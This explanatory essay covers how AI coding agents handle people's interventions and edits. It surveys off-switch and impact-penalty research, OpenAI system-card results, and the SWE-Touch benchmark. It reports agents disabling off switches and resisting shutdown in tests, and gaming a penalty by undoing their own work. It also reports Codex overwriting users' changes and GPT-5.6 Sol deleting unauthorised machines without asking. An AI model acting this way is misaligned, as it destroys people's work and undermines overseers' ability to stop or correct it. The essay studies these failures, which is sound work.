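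Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make the agent undo its own work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise have carried it along until it broke. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

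The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step but had taken all its earlier actions. It also compares how the two situations would develop, so that it counts delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps later.

| Baseline | The person's timeout of 60 | The agent's logging change |
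|---|---|---|
| The file at 10:00 | Adds to the penalty until someone restores 30 | Adds to the penalty until someone undoes it |
| The file if the agent had done nothing since 10:00 | No penalty | Adds to the penalty until someone undoes it |
| The file if the agent had skipped its latest step | No penalty | Counts once, when the agent makes it |

Under the stepwise baseline, changing 60 back to 30 would count as a change made by the agent. But a penalty that covers only irreversible changes might still allow it, because the person could type 60 again.

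Krakovna and colleagues ran these tests in grid worlds with a perfect simulator, which an agent working on a real computer doesn't have. Doing nothing is also a poor baseline in some situations. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in it adds no penalty. A better baseline also doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept being stopped. With the second baseline, the agent disabled an off switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted any difference.

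### Why an uncertain agent should let the person decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for a machine to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person allow or stop it.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are

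acting = 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−20) = −2

dropping the action = 0

letting a well-informed person decide = 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6

The person stops the action only when it is bad, so the robot keeps the gain from good actions and avoids the loss from bad ones. Being stopped is therefore evidence that the action was wrong, just as a push on a robot arm can be evidence about its objective. If the stops came at random, the robot would gain nothing by allowing itself to be stopped.

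Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always chooses correctly, a robot that lets them decide never does worse than it would under the alternatives, however confident it is. The proof doesn't hold for a person who makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any rate of human error. The value of letting the person decide becomes

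(chance the action is good) · (chance the person allows a good action) · gain + (chance it is bad) · (chance the person allows a bad action) · loss

If the person is right 90% of the time in both cases, the value of asking is 0.6 · 0.9 · 10 + 0.4 · 0.1 · (−20) = 4.6, still much better than acting or giving up. The value falls to zero when the person is right about 57% of the time, and below that the robot would do better to drop the action without asking.

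Human error causes more trouble when the robot is confident. The following values use the same gain and loss.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Acting | A perfect person decides | A person who is right 90% of the time decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

At 95% confidence, the robot slightly prefers to bypass the person who is right 90% of the time, and at 99% the preference is clear. If the robot is 99% confident but the true probability is still 60%, acting gives an average result of −2, not the 9.7 it expects. So the argument for deference is weakest when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when the person most needs to be able to stop it. Making the robot very uncertain isn't a good solution either, because it would ask about everything. The game doesn't account for the person's time, but anyone supervising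 several agents would notice how much of it the questions take.

### How much of this applies to language models

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa concern agents that store a value for every action in every situation and keep trying them all. Language models instead learn first to predict text, and developers then often train them further with rewards for successful results. This later training adjusts the model's behavior directly towards higher reward, so it is closer to the policy-search methods that Orseau and Armstrong left as an open question, and to the reward maximization that led the evolution strategy to disable its off switch.

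A coding agent might learn to avoid interruptions if people interrupted it during training and this lowered its reward. Without any interruptions, it couldn't learn this from experience, but it also wouldn't practice accepting interventions.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides more direct evidence about language models. It examines whether rewarding good outcomes makes a model keep taking a familiar action when the world may have changed. After this training, models switched to another action more often where switching improved the outcome and less often where it didn't, so the rewards didn't make them less willing to switch in general. But the training could reward only actions the models already tried. When the researchers made switching rare in the original training text, the rewards made it even rarer.

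If a model rarely accepts a person's unexpected edits, its training runs may contain no examples of that behavior to reinforce. Suppose the model accepts such an edit in one run out of 1,000, and developers train it on eight runs of each task. The probability that at least one of the eight contains the right behavior is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. If the model accepted the edit in one run out of ten, the probability would be about 57%. Developers can avoid relying on chance by adding examples of the right behavior or by training directly against the wrong one, as OpenAI has done with reverting users' edits.

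The off-switch game is more useful as advice than as a description of language models, which don't necessarily calculate expected values before they act. Overconfidence is still a problem, because an agent that is wrongly sure that a timeout of 60 is a typing error will see no reason to ask. The lesson about baselines also applies to ordinary instructions. If a person tells an agent to leave everything else as it found it and then raises the timeout from 30 to 60, an agent that follows the instruction literally may change it back to 30.

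Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, but a coding agent that undoes a person's change to a timeout setting is probably just correcting a mismatch with the old value in its plan or record. Telling the agent who made the change and blocking its writes to settings the person owns would help, whether or not it had also learned to resist intervention.

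## Should the person's change be kept or questioned?

Blocking an agent's writes to a setting the person has changed works well if the change was right, but it also protects mistakes. If the person meant to raise the timeout from 30 to 60 but typed 6, an agent that protects the 6 will leave every slow request failing. OpenAI has trained its coding models to preserve people's edits. SWE-Touch, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, measures how agents handle incorrect edits.

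### Rewarding agents for leaving edits alone

The main argument for keeping a person's edit is that wrongly reverting it can do more harm than wrongly keeping it. Someone can still find a bad edit left in the file, but reverting a good one may destroy the only copy. The person also often knows something the agent doesn't, such as which requests have been failing.

Agents don't reliably behave this way without training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its coding models, warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can involve commands that permanently delete data. OpenAI observed that its Codex models attempted destructive actions more often when they encountered a user's edits during a task. In the forum thread *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user reported that whenever they changed, added or moved files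 while Codex was working, it restored them to the previous commit as part of its "clean up". A reply recommended giving the agent its own branch.

OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user, a second model that made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

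OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on two tests. The first measures whether an agent preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destruction. The second requires the agent to undo its own changes after a long task, in a workspace that also contains a simulated user's work. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own work reverted perfectly | User's work preserved |
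|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

### Why GPT-5.3-Codex got better and worse

GPT-5.3-Codex avoided more destructive actions than its predecessor but did worse on both reversion scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which published those two scores, does not explain why it did worse on them.

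The training reward suggests a partial explanation. An agent can avoid reverting the user's edits by not reverting anything, so GPT-5.3-Codex had little need to learn which changes were its own. But if the model had simply become reluctant to revert, it would also have left the user's work alone in the reversion test, where it scored only 0.08 for preserving that work.

More likely, the model reverted when the task called for it but undid too much. Suppose the agent turns on detailed logging, and the person raises the timeout to 60 in the same file and then asks the agent to undo its work. The easiest way is to restore the whole file from the last commit, which also returns the timeout to 30. To undo only the logging change, the agent has to identify which lines it wrote, and the new reward didn't train it to do that. The fall could also be partly due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't report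 how many cases it used.

OpenAI's next step fits this explanation. It trained later models specifically to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting a simulated user's work, and scores on both tasks rose. Assuming every perfect reversion also preserved the user's work, GPT-5.4 completely undid its own changes in about a third of the cases where that work survived, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine-tenths. Most of the progress between those two models therefore came from keeping better track of their own changes. GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of cases, but OpenAI chose long and difficult cases, so it should do better in ordinary use.

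### Preserving the edit and finishing the task

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a different version of the first test, in which the agent must complete a task without overwriting changes and data that OpenAI had put in its way. It gives one score for avoiding overwrites and another for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
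|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column is more useful, because an agent can avoid overwriting anything just by stopping when it first finds something unexpected. GPT-5.5 completed the task in only half the cases where it left the user's data alone. Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, was slightly less careful but slightly better at finishing the task, so the two models tied on the combined score.

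OpenAI tested and deployed its earlier models with extra prompts that told them to be careful about overwriting. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwrites without such prompts, so that they could work more independently. The earlier scores therefore reflect both the prompts and the models' training.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol deleted

The same card describes a case in which greater independence went wrong. An OpenAI employee had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed worktrees. After the user objected, it stopped and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

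Sol found that the world didn't match its instructions and guessed what the user must have meant, though it wasn't correcting anyone's edit. An agent makes the same kind of guess when it decides that a timeout of 60 is an error. The worktrees also didn't protect the work inside them, because a separate copy can still be deleted.

OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, and did so more often than GPT-5.5, though the rates were low. OpenAI suspects this was partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and found that the problem could be worse when the instructions stressed persistence. It advises people to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

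Users outside OpenAI reported losses too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac after the agent ran a command that deletes files permanently. Shumer had given it full access to the computer.

The next generation was more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in workplace applications such as email and project management, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases when it had no policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, and in none when it had one. Astra took none with or without the policy. OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra, by changing something partway through a task, such as withdrawing a permission. The agents adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which a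 permission explicitly changed. These tests cover damage and permissions in general, so they don't show how Astra would treat an unexplained edit.

### How SWE-Touch builds a wrong edit

If an agent always keeps people's edits, a mistaken edit can ruin the task. Tan and colleagues created such mistakes on purpose, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, each with tests that a correct repair must pass.

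Three models first attempted each task, and the researchers looked for code that all three had edited or, failing that, read. A separate agent running GPT-5.5 then made a small edit in or near that code. It could see the correct repair and was told to imitate a confident developer with a mistaken belief about how the program works. The edits averaged 7 lines and weren't allowed to change the tests or contain obvious sabotage such as syntax errors.

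The researchers used the project's tests to check that each edit really conflicted with the task.

| Version of the code | Required test result |
|---|---|
| Original with the correct repair | Pass |
| Original with the wrong edit | Fail |
| Original with the wrong edit and the correct repair | Fail |

The last requirement means an agent can't succeed by adding the correct repair and ignoring the person's code. Of the 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that met all three requirements. In another 42, the correct repair could no longer be applied to the edited code, so the combined version couldn't be tested, but the researchers used the edit anyway. They found no suitable edit for the remaining 8 and sent only messages.

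During the test, the software inserts the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant code. GPT-4o, playing a user who sincerely believes the edit is right, writes a message to accompany it. This can happen up to three times. The simulated user first asks the agent to build on the edit, then becomes firmer, and finally insists that the agent stop reverting the code. If the agent has removed the edit in the meantime, the software tries to put it back.

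In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, was saving a renamed record to the wrong database. The correct fix is to specify the right database in the line that saves the record. The simulated user had added a check a few lines earlier that stops the renaming for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 made the correct fix, but the task still failed because the user's check stopped the renaming before the program reached the fixed line.

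### Results for nine models

Each model attempted the 200 tasks three times alone and three times with the wrong edits. The table shows the average percentage of tasks each model solved, with the change in percentage points.

| Model | Alone | With wrong edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | −4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | −4.8 |
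| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. The two best models lost very little, and both now have stronger successors, so wrong edits of this size may no longer lower the leading agents' scores much on short repairs. But how well a model works alone doesn't fully predict its loss. MiniMax M2.7, for example, ranked third alone and eighth with the edits.

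To test longer tasks, the researchers took 25 from each of two harder collections, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, and inserted a different wrong edit a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Even the best models, Opus and GPT-5.5, lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE, though neither lost any on SWE-Bench Pro. These losses are weak evidence, because with two runs of each task they amount to only five and four runs.

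### Silent edits and helpful edits

A loss could come from the message, the edit or the interruption itself. To separate the effects of the message and the edit, the researchers tested four models with each one alone. The results are changes in percentage points, based on one run per setting.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.7 Max | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | −2.0 | +2.5 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
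| Silent edits only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.5 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −12.0 |

Most of these differences amount to a handful of tasks and could be chance. The clear exception is MiniMax, which lost nearly 10 points when the edits were unannounced and did no better when the user announced them. Announcing a change makes it easier to notice, but here the user was also endorsing code that was wrong.

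For the other control, the researchers inserted a harmless edit, a small step towards the correct repair that wasn't enough to pass the tests. The average result for seven models changed by only 0.1 points, whereas wrong edits lowered their average by 7.2 points. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the harmless edit arrived only once. But a single wrong edit lowered MiniMax M2.7's result by 12 points, so the content of the edit seems to matter much more than the interruption.

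### Why agents failed

Tan and colleagues examined all 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the edits but had solved it without them. In 63.3%, the conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with different code that was also wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected behavior. GPT-5.5 labeled the runs, although it had also written the edits and was one of the models tested. It wasn't shown which model had produced each run.

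Some of these failures may not have been caused by the edits. When the researchers compared the majority result for each model and task, 215 model-task pairs went from solved to unsolved, but 71 went from unsolved to solved. Some of the 215 would probably have changed by chance too.

MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro left the person's code active in more than 70% of their failures, compared with 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus more often removed the code and then got the replacement wrong.

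In one case, Opus ignored the person's messages because it decided they were a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It then wrote the correct repair itself but never removed the person's code. The software had inserted that code three times, so the final file contained the repair followed by three copies of the wrong code. Opus checked its work but misread the faulty result as success.

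Across the nine models, those that more often revised or removed the edit in their failed runs tended to lose less overall. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. This doesn't show that challenging an edit protects an agent, because the sample is small and stronger models may be better at both spotting mistakes and repairing them. The revision rates also come only from failed runs, so revising the edit wasn't enough in those cases.

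A smaller sample of 90 runs included 47 successes. The researchers looked at what agents did after the last edit in each run. Agents opposed the edit in 64 runs, and 46 of those succeeded. They kept it or took no clear position in the other 26, and only one of those succeeded. The design more or less guarantees this result, because the tests can hardly pass while the wrong code is active.

### Do the two kinds of test conflict?

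In theory, the two approaches reward opposite habits. An agent that never touches a person's code would do well on OpenAI's test of destructive actions and badly on SWE-Touch. An agent that always removes a person's code and then repairs the program correctly would get the opposite results. SWE-Touch wouldn't penalize this agent for removing harmless edits, because it scores only whether the final program works.

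Yet GPT-5.5 did well on both tests. It had the best score of OpenAI's four models for avoiding destructive actions and the smallest loss on SWE-Touch, where it opposed the final edit in nine of the ten runs sampled. So training a model to preserve edits doesn't seem to force it to accept bad ones. But these results don't show that GPT-5.5 can tell good edits from bad. OpenAI tested it with added instructions to be cautious, and Tan and colleagues ran it in a different, simpler program. Perhaps the instructions made it preserve edits in OpenAI's test, and without them it was free to remove edits in SWE-Touch.

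GPT-5.5's failures show that caution can lead an agent to fail. One task was to stop Astropy, an astronomy library, from automatically converting a certain kind of array. The simulated user had added code that kept the conversion for a subtype. GPT-5.5 inspected the changes to avoid reverting anything by accident, planned to remove only the general conversion, and failed the task. By then the user had contradicted the earlier messages and called the added code unnecessary, so GPT-5.5 had good reason to ask about it.

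Asking the user about their change can't help much in SWE-Touch, because the simulated user is instructed never to express uncertainty and will at best reply with another insistent message. Real people can look again and admit a mistake. SWE-Touch also counts it as correct to overrule someone who has told the agent three times to leave their code alone. That makes sense if the original bug report defines the task, but a real user can change the task, and their latest message is normally the best guide to what they want now.

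How the agent removes an edit also matters, because the person may want the work back. On SWE-Touch, Opus typically used git's `checkout` or `stash` command and then rewrote the code. Restoring a file with `checkout` discards its uncommitted changes, while `stash` saves them so they can be restored. SWE-Touch gives both the same score.

Tan and colleagues want future training to mix helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that agents neither accept every edit nor automatically revert it. A test with the same mix of edits would have to score whether the program works, whether the agent keeps good edits, and whether it tells the person what it changed.

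### Four responses to a timeout of 6

Suppose an agent is trying to make some slow requests succeed, each of which takes about 40 seconds. While it works, the person changes the timeout from 30 to 6. The person may have meant to type 60, or may have chosen 6 deliberately, for example to stop stuck requests from tying up the server. The agent has four reasonable responses.

| Response | If the 6 is a mistake | If the 6 is deliberate |
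|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Slow requests fail until someone corrects the number | The person's decision stands, but the task needs a different solution |
| Work around it by giving slow requests their own timeout of 60 | Slow requests succeed, but others may still fail after 6 seconds | Both aims may be met, or the person's change may lose its effect |
| Ask | One interruption, then the right number | One interruption, then a revised task |
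| Replace it with 60 and report the change | The problem is solved | The person has to notice the report and restore the 6 |

Working around the edit leaves the person's line intact, and it is the best option if the two aims are compatible, as when the person wanted a short limit only for ordinary requests. If the aims conflict, a workaround overrides the person less visibly than changing the limit would, so the agent needs to report it just as clearly as a replacement.

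A simple calculation, with made-up costs, helps to choose among the others. If *p* is the chance that the edit is a mistake, the average costs are

keeping = *p* · cost of leaving a mistake in place

asking = cost of an interruption

replacing and reporting = (1 − *p*) · cost of overriding a deliberate change

Suppose an interruption takes 5 minutes of the person's time. In a local test copy, leaving a mistake in place leads to 20 minutes of debugging. If the agent overrides a deliberate change there, the person loses only the 2 minutes needed to read the report and restore the 6. On a live service, either error takes up 60 minutes.

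| Where the file is | Chance of a mistake | Keep | Ask | Replace and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy | 5% | **1** | 5 | 1.9 |
| Local copy | 80% | 16 | 5 | **0.4** |
| Live service | 5% | **3** | 5 | 57 |
| Live service | 80% | 48 | **5** | 12 |

In the local copy, asking never saves time, because undoing a wrong replacement is quicker than answering a question. The agent should keep the edit if the chance that it is a mistake is below about 9%, and otherwise replace it. On the live service, the agent should ask whenever that chance is between about 8% and 92%. The agent should therefore ask over a wider range of probabilities when an action is harder to undo.

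The weak point of this calculation is *p*, which the agent has to estimate. As in the off-switch game, the calculation fails when the agent is confidently wrong, so requiring evidence, such as a failing test, is safer before the agent overrides anyone. Even then, if a 40-second request fails under a 6-second limit, the agent learns what the edit does but not whether the person intended it.

Replacing an edit is also easy to undo only if the agent saves the person's version first and the person reads the report in time, which someone who supervises many agents may not do. Questions are also more disruptive for that person, and coding agents already stop to ask fairly often. OpenAI treats needless requests for permission as a fault, and one of its GPT-5.6 tests covers agents that ask for confirmation to avoid doing a task that is already clear. Its developer documentation describes GPT-6 Astra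 as filling in routine gaps itself and asking when the answer could change the outcome, which is a reasonable rule for the timeout too. If the person is away, the agent can keep the 6, finish the work that doesn't depend on it and ask when they return.

Once the person has answered, the estimate of *p* matters much less. If they confirm that they want 6, the agent should keep that value, even if it still thinks they are wrong. It can show them a slow request failing and suggest a separate timeout. It shouldn't report the task as complete while slow requests still fail.
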